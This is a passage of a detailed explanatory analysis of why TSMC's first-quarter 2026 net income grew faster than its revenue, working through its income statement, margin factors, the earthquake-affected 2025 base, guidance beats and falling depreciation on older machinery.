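# Why TSMC's profit grew faster than its revenue in the first quarter of 2026

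## How does TSMC earn its money, and what decides its profit?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry. A foundry manufactures chips that its customers have designed, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, including processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the first quarter of 2026, its net income grew 58.3% from a year earlier, while its revenue grew 35.1%. Several parts of a company's accounts can produce a gap that large, and the most likely ones for a foundry depend on how it makes chips and charges for them.

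### What a foundry sells

TSMC started in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in 1987 to make chips for other companies and sell none under its own name, which was then a new business model. Customers could give it their designs without helping a competitor. "Fabless" companies, which design chips but own no chip factory (or "fab"), grew up around this model. According to its annual report, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. It estimated its share of the foundry industry at 40%, up from 34% in 2024. Its definition of the industry is broad, including packaging, testing and companies that manufacture their own designs, but excluding memory chips.

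TSMC's basic product is the wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory builds many copies of a chip at once, layer by layer, before cutting them apart. The newer factories use wafers 12 inches across. Some older ones use 8-inch wafers, which have four-ninths of the area, so TSMC counts capacity and shipments in 12-inch equivalents. Its factories could produce more than 17 million 12-inch equivalents in 2025.

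TSMC earned 968 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$) from wafers in the first quarter of 2026, or 85% of its revenue, based on figures in its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026). The other 15% is listed as "others", which covers packaging (putting finished chips in protective cases and wiring them up), testing, design services and masks, the plates that carry a circuit's pattern. Advanced packaging, which joins several chips side by side or stacked so that they work almost as one, earned slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, up from about 8% in 2024, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Dividing total revenue by the number of wafers shipped therefore counts some packaging revenue as wafer sales.

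### Nodes, customers and AI chips

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC names most of its nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer node, so 3-nanometre (N3) came after 5-nanometre (N5). The number once referred to a physical dimension of the transistor, the tiny switch used to build circuits, but is now only a label.

Each new node fits more transistors into the same area and makes them faster or more energy-efficient. In its report on 2020, TSMC said 3-nanometre would fit up to 70% more logic circuitry into the same area than 5-nanometre, with up to 15% more performance and up to 30% less power. The gain in density is smaller for A14, a later node that TSMC plans to produce in volume from 2028. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei put it at close to 20% over 2-nanometre, though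 this figure is for the chip and so is not quite comparable with the 3-nanometre figure for logic circuits. A14 also offers 10% to 15% more speed at the same power, or 25% to 30% less power at the same speed.

TSMC calls its 7-nanometre and newer nodes "advanced". In the first quarter of 2026, 5-nanometre brought in 36% of wafer revenue, 3-nanometre 25% and 7-nanometre 13%. These rounded shares add up to 74%, the figure TSMC quotes, but the unrounded amounts come to 75%. The 2-nanometre node had entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025 but did not yet have its own line in the first-quarter accounts. Old nodes keep selling for a long time, and 28-nanometre alone still brought in NT$69 billion that quarter.

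Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for 75% of the quarter's revenue, wherever the chips were shipped. A TSMC statement about its American factories, reposted by invest24, names Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm among its customers. Sales are concentrated among a few customers, and the ten largest owed 84% of the money TSMC had yet to collect at the end of March 2026.

Chips for high-performance computing made up 61% of the quarter's revenue, the largest share of any use, and smartphone chips came second with 26%. High-performance computing is a poor measure of AI revenue because it also includes chips for personal computers, game consoles and mobile-network base stations. AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic for AI models, made up a "high-teens" percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and the company expects them to contribute more to its growth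 than any other product.

Running an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, most of which a chip can do in parallel. The model's speed depends heavily on how many arithmetic units fit on the chip and how much electricity they use, since a data centre has limited power and cooling. A newer node fits more units on the chip and reduces the power each one uses. Advanced packaging places the processor close to its memory, so data travels a shorter distance. When an analyst asked in January 2026 why customers were moving to 2-nanometre chips despite the rising cost per transistor, Wei answered that performance had improved by more than the cost. If he is right, a customer can pay more for a wafer and still get cheaper computation.

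### From revenue to net income

An income statement starts with sales and subtracts each type of cost in turn. The table shows the main lines for the first quarter of 2026. The shares are calculated from the accounts, and rounding causes small differences between them.

| Line | NT$ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 1,134.1 | 100.0% |
| Cost of revenue | −382.8 | 33.8% |
| Gross profit | 751.3 | 66.2% |
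| Operating expenses | −94.0 | 8.3% |
| Other operating income, net | +1.7 | 0.1% |
| Operating income | 659.0 | 58.1% |
| Non-operating items, net | +28.8 | 2.5% |
| Income before tax | 687.8 | 60.6% |
| Income tax | −115.0 | 10.1% |
| Net income | 572.8 | 50.5% |

Revenue is what customers owe for goods they have received, less an allowance for returns and rebates. According to the accounting policies in its 2025 statements, TSMC generally records a sale when the goods reach the place the customer has specified. Half-finished wafers are inventory and don't yet count as revenue. Payments that customers make in advance to reserve capacity don't count as revenue when TSMC receives them either. TSMC held NT$150 billion of these payments at the end of March 2026 and listed them as liabilities.

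Cost of revenue is the cost of making what the company sold: materials, electricity, factory wages and depreciation. Depreciation spreads the price of a machine or building over its accounting life, which is five years for TSMC's machinery. Many of these costs barely change when a factory produces more. Gross profit is revenue minus cost of revenue.

Operating expenses are the costs of running the company other than manufacturing. Research and development made up 72% of them in the quarter, and administration and marketing made up the rest. Operating income, the profit from the chip business itself, is gross profit minus these expenses, adjusted for a small amount of other operating items, such as gains on the disposal of old equipment.

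Non-operating items are TSMC's financial income and expenses. The largest by far was NT$28.9 billion of interest income, mostly from a cash balance of about NT$3 trillion. These items also include the interest TSMC pays on its debt, and gains and losses on the foreign currency it holds or owes.

Income tax was 16.7% of income before tax. That rate can change sharply between quarters. TSMC forecast about 20% for the second quarter because it would have to set aside money for a tax on profits it has not paid out to shareholders. What remains after tax is net income. Of this quarter's net income, NT$0.3 billion belongs to outside investors in subsidiaries such as the Japanese factory company, of which TSMC owns 73%. The headline profit of NT$572.5 billion is the part that belongs to TSMC's own shareholders.

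Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, operating margin is operating income as a share of revenue, and net margin is net income as a share of revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC's gross margin was 66.2%, its operating margin was 58.1% and its net margin was 50.5%.

Because a margin is already a percentage, a change in it can be given in percentage points or as a percentage change, and the two numbers are very different. TSMC's gross margin rose from 56.1% in 2024 to 59.9% in 2025. That is an increase of 3.8 percentage points, or 380 basis points, the unit used on earnings calls (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The percentage change is 6.8%, because 3.8 is 6.8% of 56.1.

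The percentage change is the one that feeds into profit growth. Gross profit equals revenue multiplied by gross margin, so the growth of gross profit follows from the growth of the other two:

1 + growth of gross profit = (1 + growth of revenue) × (new gross margin ÷ old gross margin)

In 2025, TSMC's revenue grew by 31.6% in NT dollars and its gross margin was 1.068 times the previous year's, so gross profit grew by about 40% (1.316 × 1.068 ≈ 1.4). Gross profit grows faster than revenue only when gross margin rises. Likewise, operating income grows faster than revenue only when operating margin rises, and net income only when net margin rises.

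TSMC's revenue growth depends on the currency used to measure it. "Substantially all" of its sales are in US dollars, and the company converts each one into NT dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the transaction. First-quarter revenue of US$35.9 billion became NT$1,134.1 billion, at an average of about NT$31.6 to the US dollar. In 2025, revenue rose by 35.9% in US dollars but by 31.6% in NT dollars, because the NT dollar had strengthened.

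### The six factors

TSMC has its own account of what moves its profitability. On TSMC's *Q1 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, named six factors, in this order and these words:

1. "Leadership technology development and ramp-up". A new node starts with a low margin, because the factory bears heavy depreciation before output has built up. In 2022 TSMC's yardstick for reaching the company's average gross margin was seven to eight quarters, and it warned that 3-nanometre would make this harder. Once the machines are fully depreciated, Huang said in April 2026, a node's gross margin is generally very high.
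2. "Pricing". A higher price for the same wafer adds to revenue and adds nothing to the cost of making it, so the whole increase reaches gross profit.
3. "Cost reduction". TSMC bargains with its suppliers and tries to get more wafers out of the machines it already has. In January 2026 Wei gave the example of using AI in the factories, where a productivity gain of 1% or 2% is in effect free.
4. "Capacity utilization". This is the share of a factory's possible output that it is producing. Much of the cost is fixed, as TSMC explained in its annual report for 2020, so a fuller factory spreads that cost over more wafers.
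5. "Technology mix". The shares of wafer revenue that come from each node, or node mix, matter because nodes differ in both price and margin. A shift towards newer nodes raises revenue per wafer, but it can lower the average margin if the newest node is still in its expensive early period.
6. "Foreign exchange rate". A weaker NT dollar turns the same US-dollar price into more NT dollars. In early 2022 the rate averaged NT$27.95 to the dollar where TSMC had assumed NT$27.6, and that small difference was worth about half a percentage point of gross margin.

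TSMC (2022) repeated the list three months later with "cost" in place of "cost reduction". Huang still referred to the six factors in April 2026, and again on the second-quarter call, in the transcript published by AllMind (2026). He usually cites them to explain gross margin. They do not include interest income or tax, which both affect net income.

The factors also overlap. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre machines in Tainan to 3-nanometre work, which changes the node mix, the utilisation of both nodes and the cost of a wafer. In his prepared remarks, Huang tends to give figures for the effect of the exchange rate and the margin lost to new nodes, but he mentions pricing, cost reduction and utilisation without figures. Outsiders have to estimate those three from the accounts.

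Pricing is the most contested of the six. In January 2026 Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, told TSMC that its average selling price (ASP) per wafer had risen by around 20% for the second year running, partly because of price increases and partly because newer nodes made up more of the total. Huang replied that price was "just one" of six factors. He said that over the last few years the benefit from pricing had been just enough to cover inflation in the cost of equipment, materials and labour, and that the higher profitability had come from full factories, better productivity and moving capacity between nodes. TrendForce's *TSMC Addresses Speculations of a 20% Wafer ASP Increase* (2026) reports his answer under a headline saying that price is not the main profit driver, but does not test the claim. TSMC has a reason to play down what it gains from raising prices, because it negotiates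 them every year with customers who can listen to these calls.

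## How large was the gap, and where did it open?

In NT dollars, TSMC's net income grew 58.3% from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, while its revenue grew 35.1%, a gap of 23.2 percentage points. Revenue rose by NT$294.8 billion and net income by NT$210.9 billion, so the added profit after tax was equal to about 72% of the added revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, net income was 43% of revenue.

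### Growth line by line

The table compares the two quarters using the income statements in TSMC's accounts. The growth rates are calculated from the unrounded amounts and match TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) wherever it gives a rate.

| Line | Q1 2025, NT$ billion | Q1 2026, NT$ billion | Change | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 839.3 | 1,134.1 | +294.8 | 35.1% |
| Cost of revenue | 345.9 | 382.8 | +36.9 | 10.7% |
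| Gross profit | 493.4 | 751.3 | +257.9 | 52.3% |
| Operating expenses | 85.2 | 94.0 | +8.8 | 10.4% |
| Other operating items, net | −1.1 | +1.7 | +2.8 | – |
| Operating income | 407.1 | 659.0 | +251.9 | 61.9% |
| Non-operating items, net | 23.8 | 28.8 | +5.0 | 21.1% |
| Income before tax | 430.9 | 687.8 | +256.9 | 59.6% |
| Income tax | 70.2 | 115.0 | +44.8 | 63.9% |
| Net income | 360.7 | 572.8 | +212.1 | 58.8% |
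| Net income of TSMC's own shareholders | 361.6 | 572.5 | +210.9 | 58.3% |

If revenue in the first quarter of 2025 is set at 100, cost of revenue was 41.2 and gross profit was 58.8. A year later, revenue was 135.1 but cost of revenue had risen only to 45.6, so gross profit was 89.5, an increase of 52.3%.

Operating expenses also grew more slowly than revenue, from 10.2 to 11.2 on this scale, so operating income rose 61.9%, from 48.5 to 78.5.

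Most of the gap between revenue growth and operating income growth came from cost of revenue. If cost of revenue had grown by 35.1%, like revenue, it would have been NT$467.4 billion, which is NT$84.6 billion more than it was. Operating expenses would have been NT$21.1 billion higher at the same growth rate, and the other operating items add NT$3.2 billion, for a total of NT$108.9 billion. The growth column alone makes operating expenses look more important than they were. It shows the gap widening by 17.1 points at gross profit and by another 9.6 points at operating income, but the second step compares operating expenses with a gross profit that had already grown by 52%.

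That total is the operating income TSMC earned beyond what its early-2025 operating margin would have produced on the same sales. Cost of revenue accounts for 78% of it, operating expenses for 19% and the other items for 3%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the factories, whose costs rose by NT$37 billion while sales rose by NT$295 billion.

Within operating expenses, research and development grew by 19.8% and marketing by 17.6%, both well below revenue growth. General and administrative costs fell by 12.3%, but this had little effect on operating income growth, which would still have been about 60% if those costs had grown as fast as research and development.

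Non-operating items narrow the gap slightly. They brought in NT$5 billion more than a year earlier, but they grew by 21.1%, much more slowly than operating income, so including them lowers profit growth to 59.6%. Most non-operating income is interest, which grew by 16.1%. TSMC also gained NT$6.2 billion on foreign exchange but lost NT$5.1 billion on financial instruments, nearly all of it on forward contracts that hedge against currency movements.

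Tax took off another 0.8 points because the tax rate rose from 16.3% to 16.7% of income before tax. Outside investors in TSMC's subsidiaries account for the last half point. Their share of the subsidiaries' results went from a loss of NT$0.8 billion in early 2025 to a profit of NT$0.3 billion a year later, so the profit attributable to TSMC's own shareholders grew a little less than total profit.

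Earnings per share grew by 58.3%, the same rate as profit, because the number of shares hardly changed. Share buybacks, which can make earnings per share grow faster than profit, did not contribute.

### One set of sales, two currencies

TSMC's revenue for the quarter grew by 35.1% in NT dollars and 40.6% in US dollars, because the US dollar's average value fell by 3.9%, from NT$32.88 in the first quarter of 2025 to NT$31.59 a year later.

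In its results announcement, TSMC (2026) gave revenue growth in both NT and US dollars but profit growth only in NT dollars. Comparing the 58.3% growth in profit with the 40.6% growth in US dollar revenue mixes the two currencies and gives a misleading gap of 17.7 points.

Dividing each quarter's net income by its average exchange rate shows that profit in US dollars grew 64.8%, from US$11.00 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to US$18.12 billion in the first quarter of 2026. AP's *TSMC* (2026) gives the same figure for 2026. Reuters' *TSMC Q1 profit jumps 58% to record, beats expectations* (2026) gives US$18.2 billion because it used a later exchange rate of NT$31.518 to the US dollar.

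TSMC's shares trade in New York as American depositary receipts (ADRs), each representing five ordinary shares. Earnings per ADR, which provide another check, rose 64.6%, from US$2.12 to US$3.49. Rounding to the nearest cent is enough to explain the difference from 64.8%.

| Currency | Revenue growth | Net income growth | Gap | Net income growth factor ÷ revenue growth factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
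| NT dollars | 35.1% | 58.3% | 23.2 points | 1.17 |
| US dollars | 40.6% | 64.8% | 24.2 points | 1.17 |

The last column is the same in both rows because the conversion changes revenue and profit by the same proportion. It also equals the new net margin divided by the old one, 50.5% ÷ 43.1%. The reporting currency therefore can't explain why profit outgrew revenue. The exchange rate can still change the margin, which is why it is one of TSMC's six factors.

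### Was early 2025 a weak base?

A weak earlier period can make growth look impressive, and TSMC did face some difficulties in the first quarter of 2025. Demand for smartphone chips was seasonally low, and revenue fell 5.1% in US dollars from the previous quarter. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck Taiwan on January 21, and strong aftershocks followed through the Lunar New Year holiday.

The earthquake caused no structural damage to the fabs, but TSMC had to scrap some of the wafers in production. In a statement that February, TSMC (2025) estimated the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance and expected revenue near the low end of its forecast of US$25 billion to US$25.8 billion. It then recovered much of the lost production. On TSMC's *TSM Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang reported revenue of US$25.53 billion, slightly above the middle of the range. He said the earthquake lowered gross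 margin by 60 basis points, so without it the margin would have been about 59.4% rather than 58.8%.

The accounts confirm the loss of about NT$5.3 billion and record most of it in cost of revenue and other operating items. The total already includes a NT$1.3 billion write-down of damaged machinery. Adding the NT$5.3 billion back to the 2025 quarter reduces operating income growth from 61.9% to 59.8%. If the loss lowered TSMC's tax bill at that quarter's average rate, net income growth falls from 58.3% to 56.4%.

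A few smaller items also increased profit growth. In early 2025, TSMC lost NT$0.8 billion on equipment it sold or retired and NT$0.2 billion on disposing of a subsidiary. A year later, it gained NT$0.6 billion on equipment it sold or retired. Excluding these items and the effect of the earthquake, net income grew by 55.9%. That leaves a gap of 20.8 percentage points, so the unusual items explain about a tenth of the original 23.2-point gap.

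This calculation leaves out any sales that TSMC permanently lost because of the earthquake. Suppose revenue would otherwise have reached the top of the forecast range, and all of the missing NT$9 billion would have been pre-tax profit. Both assumptions favor the weak-base explanation. Revenue would then have grown by 33.7% and net income by 53.2%, still a gap of almost 20 percentage points.

Early 2025 also looks fairly ordinary compared with the quarters on either side. The table shows margins from TSMC's quarterly reports, including a few calculated from the reported changes.

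| Quarter | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q1 2024 | 53.1% | 42.0% |
| Q4 2024 | 59.0% | 49.0% |
| Q1 2025 | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| Q2 2025 | 58.6% | 49.6% |
| Q3 2025 | 59.5% | 50.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 62.3% | 54.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 66.2% | 58.1% |

Gross margin in early 2025 was 5.7 points higher than a year earlier, according to AnySilicon's *TSMC's Financial Results* (2025), which reposts the company's report. It was also slightly higher than in the second quarter of 2025, partly because a stronger NT dollar took about 2.2 points off the second-quarter margin, by TSMC's estimate.

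The table also shows that most of the gap opened in the last two quarters. Gross margin rose by 7.4 points over the year, but only 0.7 points of that had come by the third quarter of 2025. The fourth quarter added 2.8 points and the first quarter of 2026 another 3.9. An explanation therefore has to account for why the margin jumped in those two quarters, or for what had been holding it down before them. A cause that acted equally throughout the year, such as a gradual improvement in efficiency, would not fit this pattern well.

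Profit had been growing faster than revenue for some time, but the gap had been smaller. In the first quarter of 2025, supposedly a weak quarter, net income rose by 60.3% from a year earlier and revenue by 41.6%, according to TSMC (2025). Over the two years from the first quarter of 2024, net income rose by about 150% and revenue by 91%.

According to TSMC's *Business Report* (2026), net income grew by 46.4% in 2025 and revenue by 31.6%, a gap of 14.8 percentage points. (In US dollars, the figures were 51.2% and 35.9%.) In the fourth quarter, net income grew by 35.0% and revenue by 20.5%, a gap of 14.5 points. The gap then widened to 23.2 points in the first quarter of 2026.

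### How much of it was a surprise?

TSMC publishes a forecast, called guidance, for each coming quarter. In January 2026, it forecast first-quarter revenue of US$34.6 billion to US$35.8 billion, a gross margin of 63% to 65% and an operating margin of 54% to 56%, assuming an exchange rate of NT$31.6 to the US dollar (TSMC, 2026).

Revenue was US$35.9 billion, just above TSMC's guidance range. The margins exceeded their ranges by much more. The gross margin of 66.2% was 1.2 percentage points above the top of its range, and the operating margin of 58.1% was 2.1 points above. TrendForce's *TSMC 1Q26 Net Income Soars 58% YoY to NT$572.5B Record* (2026) notes that the gross margin was a record, surpassing the 62.3% set one quarter earlier.

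On TSMC's April call, Huang gave two main reasons why gross margin beat the forecast. The factories had been fuller than expected, and efforts to reduce costs had gone better. He didn't say how much each had contributed. When he compared the quarter with the previous one, he also cited a more favourable exchange rate. That can't explain why margin beat the forecast, because the average rate of NT$31.59 was almost exactly what TSMC had assumed.

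Prices are missing from both lists, but this is weak evidence about their role over the full year. TSMC negotiates prices annually, so it would have known about most of the 2026 increases when it made the forecast in January. A price rise already included in the forecast can lift the margin without helping it beat the forecast.

TSMC had effectively forecast two-thirds of the gap between growth in operating income and growth in revenue. The midpoint of its guidance implied revenue of about NT$1,112 billion and operating income of about NT$612 billion, up 32.5% and 50.3% from the first quarter of 2025. That is a gap of nearly 18 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 26.7 points.

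Operating income was NT$47 billion higher than the midpoint of the guidance implied. At the forecast operating margin of 55%, the extra revenue would have added NT$12 billion, and the higher margin added the other NT$35 billion. Operating margin beat the forecast because gross margin was higher and overheads were lower as a share of revenue, at 8.1% compared with the 9% implied by the guidance midpoints.

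Analysts had also expected a strong quarter, but profit beat their forecasts. Reuters cited an LSEG SmartEstimate of NT$543.3 billion, an average that gives more weight to analysts with better records. That would have meant profit growth of about 50%. The actual profit of NT$572.5 billion was 5.4% above the estimate. Newsquawk's *TSMC (TSM/2330 TT) Q1 2026 (TWD) Net Income 572.5bln* (2026) lists a similar profit forecast, NT$542.4 billion, and an expected gross margin of 64.5%.

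The forecasts for the New York-listed shares missed by a similar amount. AP reports that analysts surveyed by Zacks Investment Research expected earnings of US$3.31 per ADR and revenue of US$35.5 billion. TSMC beat the earnings forecast by 5.4% but the revenue forecast by only 1.1%, so the analysts had mainly underestimated how much of its revenue would be profit.

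## Why did costs rise so much less than sales?

TSMC shipped 28.1% more wafers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but its total depreciation fell by 5.6%, from NT$173.0 billion to NT$163.3 billion. Depreciation is the largest cost of running its factories. When a company's largest cost falls while its output grows this much, its margin usually rises sharply. It takes some work to separate the effect of ordinary operating leverage from that of old machines becoming fully depreciated.

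### An invented factory

Profit tends to grow faster than sales when some costs are fixed, an effect called operating leverage. For example, a factory might sell wafers for 100 each and spend 20 per wafer on materials and power. Its machines, building and permanent staff cost 3,000 a month regardless of how many wafers it makes, and it can make at most 80 a month.

| | Quiet month | Normal month | Busy month |
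|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wafers sold | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Capacity utilisation | 56% | 75% | 94% |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| Materials and power | 900 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Fixed costs | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Profit | 600 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 13% | 30% | 40% |

Between the normal month and the busy month, revenue grows by 25% and profit by 67%. Each extra wafer brings in 100 and costs only 20, so 80 of it is profit. In general, with prices and fixed costs unchanged:

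growth of profit = growth of sales × (revenue − variable costs) ÷ profit

Here profit rises by 25% × 4,800 ÷ 1,800, or 67%. Likewise, a 25% drop in sales from the normal month cuts profit by two-thirds. TSMC warned investors of this effect in its annual report for 2020, because its fixed costs generally don't decline when customers order less.

Fixed costs stay the same only until the factory reaches capacity. If customers want 100 wafers a month, the factory has to buy more machines, and its fixed costs jump before it sells any wafers made on them.

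Now suppose that the machines account for 1,500 of the monthly fixed costs, and that their accounting life ends after the busy month. The next month the factory still sells 75 wafers, but its fixed costs fall to 1,500 and its profit rises from 3,000 to 4,500, only because the machines have aged. Margin rises, as it does with operating leverage, but without any growth in sales. TSMC benefited from both operating leverage and machines reaching the end of their accounting life.

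### Where the money went

The notes to TSMC's first-quarter accounts list the depreciation, amortisation and staff costs included in cost of revenue. (Amortisation is the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as software and technology licences.) Subtracting these from cost of revenue leaves all other costs, such as silicon, chemicals, gases, electricity, maintenance and outside services. The growth rates and shares in the table are calculated from these figures.

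| Part of cost of revenue | Q1 2025, NT$ billion | Q1 2026, NT$ billion | Growth | Share of revenue, Q1 2025 | Share of revenue, Q1 2026 | Change, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Depreciation | 161.6 | 151.4 | −6.4% | 19.3% | 13.3% | −5.9 |
| Staff | 48.0 | 71.9 | +49.8% | 5.7% | 6.3% | +0.6 |
| Amortisation | 1.4 | 1.3 | −10.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 134.8 | 158.3 | +17.4% | 16.1% | 14.0% | −2.1 |
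| Total | 345.9 | 382.8 | +10.7% | 41.2% | 33.8% | −7.5 |

The cost of revenue fell by 7.5 percentage points as a share of revenue, so gross margin rose by the same amount (7.4 points using TSMC's rounded margins). Depreciation accounts for 5.9 of those points, or nearly 80%.

Depreciation in cost of revenue fell by 5.9 points as a share of revenue, mostly because revenue grew. Had the charge stayed at NT$161.6 billion, its share would still have dropped by 5.0 points. The fall in the charge contributed the other 0.9. Of the 5.0 points, 4.2 would have come from revenue growing by 28.1%, in line with wafer shipments. The other 0.8 came from higher revenue per wafer, which depends on prices, node mix and the exchange rate.

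Factory staff costs rose by half, much faster than revenue, and reduced gross margin by 0.6 percentage points. One reason is that TSMC sets aside a percentage of its pre-tax income each quarter for a profit-sharing bonus. The bonus grew by 58.3%, from NT$21.7 billion to NT$34.3 billion, the same rate as net income. In both quarters it came to about 4.8% of the group's pre-tax income before the bonus. Because the bonus rises and falls with profit, it makes TSMC's profit less sensitive to changes in revenue.

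The profit-sharing bonus can't explain the whole increase in factory staff costs. The bonus grew by NT$12.7 billion across the entire workforce, including researchers and office staff, and TSMC doesn't say how much of that went to the factories. Even if all of it had, the factories' other staff costs would still have risen by NT$11.2 billion. Across the company, staff costs excluding the bonus grew by 29%, about as fast as wafer shipments. Factory staff costs may have grown faster partly because people who had been preparing the 2-nanometre factories began to count as production staff once those factories opened, but this is a guess.

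The other costs probably grew faster than the 17.4% calculated by subtracting depreciation from cost of revenue. The depreciation in the notes includes the part that went into wafers TSMC had not yet finished or sold, while cost of revenue covers only the wafers it sold. The subtraction therefore understates the other costs when inventories rise. TSMC's inventories rose by NT$23.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with NT$5.5 billion a year earlier, when the earthquake had forced it to scrap some wafers. With those increases added back, the other costs grew by about 29%, again close to the 28.1% growth in shipments.

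Materials and power costs rose with output, as one would expect, because a factory uses both for every wafer it makes. Staff costs grew even faster, but depreciation held down the total.

### Why depreciation fell during an investment boom

TSMC's depreciation charge could fall without a cut in investment because of when depreciation starts and stops. In the year to March 2026, the company paid NT$1,292 billion for buildings and equipment, nearly twice the NT$670 billion it charged in depreciation.

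TSMC uses straight-line depreciation, which charges an equal amount in each period. With a five-year accounting life, a machine that costs NT$5 billion and has no resale value adds NT$250 million to costs in each of 20 quarters. From the 21st quarter it adds no depreciation, even if it runs exactly as before, though TSMC still pays for its power, spare parts and technicians. TSMC spreads the cost of buildings over longer periods, with 20 years for its main plants and ten for clean rooms and electrical systems.

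TSMC starts depreciating a machine only when it is available for its intended use, even if the company has already paid for it. Until then, the cost stays on the balance sheet under equipment being installed and construction in progress. That balance almost doubled in a year, from NT$912 billion at the end of March 2025 to NT$1,742 billion at the end of March 2026. If the extra NT$830 billion had all been machinery in use, it would have added about NT$41 billion a quarter to depreciation, four times the amount by which the total charge fell. The real effect would be smaller because some of the increase is buildings, which TSMC depreciates more slowly. Depreciation on all these assets will begin once they are ready for use.

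TSMC also has some discretion over the start date. It lists the decision that equipment is ready for use among its material accounting judgments and describes the criteria as subjective. There is no sign in the accounts that it delayed the start to improve its margin, and a company building several factories at once normally has a lot of unfinished equipment.

The fall in total depreciation came entirely from machinery, where depreciation dropped from NT$153.8 billion to NT$138.8 billion. Depreciation on buildings rose from NT$15.0 billion to NT$19.7 billion as new plants came into use.

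TSMC also put less new machinery into service, adding NT$137 billion in the first quarter of 2026 compared with NT$249 billion a year earlier. The machines added over the year still increased depreciation. Since machinery depreciation nevertheless fell by NT$15 billion, the machines that reached the end of their accounting life must have accounted for more than NT$15 billion of depreciation a quarter.

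#### Which machines had TSMC written off?

TSMC doesn't break down depreciation by node or publish a list of fully depreciated machines, but their share can be estimated from the quarterly depreciation charge. If machines are written off over five years, each quarter's charge is one-twentieth of the original cost of those still being depreciated. A charge of NT$138.8 billion therefore implies machines that cost about NT$2.8 trillion. TSMC's machinery in use had cost about NT$6.3 trillion, so about 56% of it by cost was fully written off, compared with just under 50% a year earlier. This estimate assumes that every machine has a five-year life and no resale value, which is only roughly true.

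The dates suggest that 5-nanometre equipment was the main source of the change. A machine whose cost reduced profit in early 2025 but not in early 2026 must have entered service between about the start of 2020 and the start of 2021. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips in volume in 2020. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says that an improved version of 5-nanometre was in its fifth year of volume production, which means it started in 2021, and that 6-nanometre, a member of the 7-nanometre family, was in its sixth, which means it started in 2020.

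The 3-nanometre node was in its fourth year in 2025, so equipment bought for it was too young to be fully depreciated. On the April 2026 call, Haas Liu of BofA Securities told the company that some 3-nanometre equipment would be fully depreciated by 2027, and Huang did not dispute the date.

The five-year life, the production dates and the fall in the depreciation charge are documented. These facts suggest fairly strongly, but do not prove, that the first 5-nanometre machines caused most of the fall. A node's start date gives only the age of its first machines, and TSMC kept buying 5-nanometre equipment after 2020. It also moves equipment between nodes, including from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre, so a machine may no longer work on its original node.

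Government grants made a smaller contribution. TSMC deducts grants for its factories in the United States, Japan, Germany and China from the cost of the assets they help to buy, which lowers later depreciation. It received NT$76.8 billion in these grants between January 2025 and March 2026. If all of that had gone towards machines already in use, it would have reduced depreciation by NT$3.8 billion a quarter. Much of it probably went to factories still under construction, where it did not yet affect depreciation. However, TSMC can deduct a grant before the cash arrives, so the reduction could have been larger than NT$3.8 billion.

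#### When did the charge fall?

Most of the rise in gross margin came in the last two quarters. TSMC's quarterly reports combine depreciation with a small amount of amortisation. In the next table, the figures for the middle of 2025 are the full-year totals minus the first and fourth quarters.

| Period | Depreciation and amortisation per quarter, NT$ billion | Share of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
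| Q1 2025 | 175.1 | 20.9% | 58.8% |
| Q2 and Q3 2025, average | 175.4 | 18.2% | 59.0% |
| Q4 2025 | 162.1 | 15.5% | 62.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 165.5 | 14.6% | 66.2% |

The charge barely moved until the fourth quarter of 2025, when it dropped by about NT$13 billion. TSMC was building up its 5-nanometre output five years earlier, in the second half of 2020, so the timing supports the inference about the machines. The drop also fits the jump in gross margin that quarter. Depreciation and amortisation fell by 2.7 percentage points as a share of revenue, and gross margin rose by 3.3 points from its mid-2025 average.

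The other rows fit less well. Up to the middle of 2025, depreciation's share of revenue fell by 2.6 points but gross margin hardly changed, partly because the stronger NT dollar offset the benefit. In the first quarter of 2026, the depreciation charge rose slightly and its share fell by only 0.9 points, but gross margin rose by 3.9 points. Depreciation explains most of the change in margin over the full year, but less than a quarter of this last rise.

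Cost of revenue fell between those last two quarters, from NT$394.1 billion to NT$382.8 billion, although TSMC shipped 5.4% more wafers. Besides the cost savings that Huang cited, timing may explain some of the drop. Inventories grew by NT$23 billion during the quarter, which TSMC attributed mainly to the start of 2-nanometre production and strong demand for 3-nanometre chips. TSMC will include the cost of making the wafers in inventory in its cost of revenue when customers receive them.

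### Fuller factories and more wafers per machine

A factory can spread its fixed costs over more wafers by raising either its capacity utilisation or its productivity. If the invented factory goes from 60 wafers a month to 75, its utilisation has risen. If its engineers find a way to make 90 wafers a month on machines that could previously make only 80, its productivity and capacity have both risen. Productivity gains matter most when a factory is already full, because they are then the only way to sell more wafers without buying machines.

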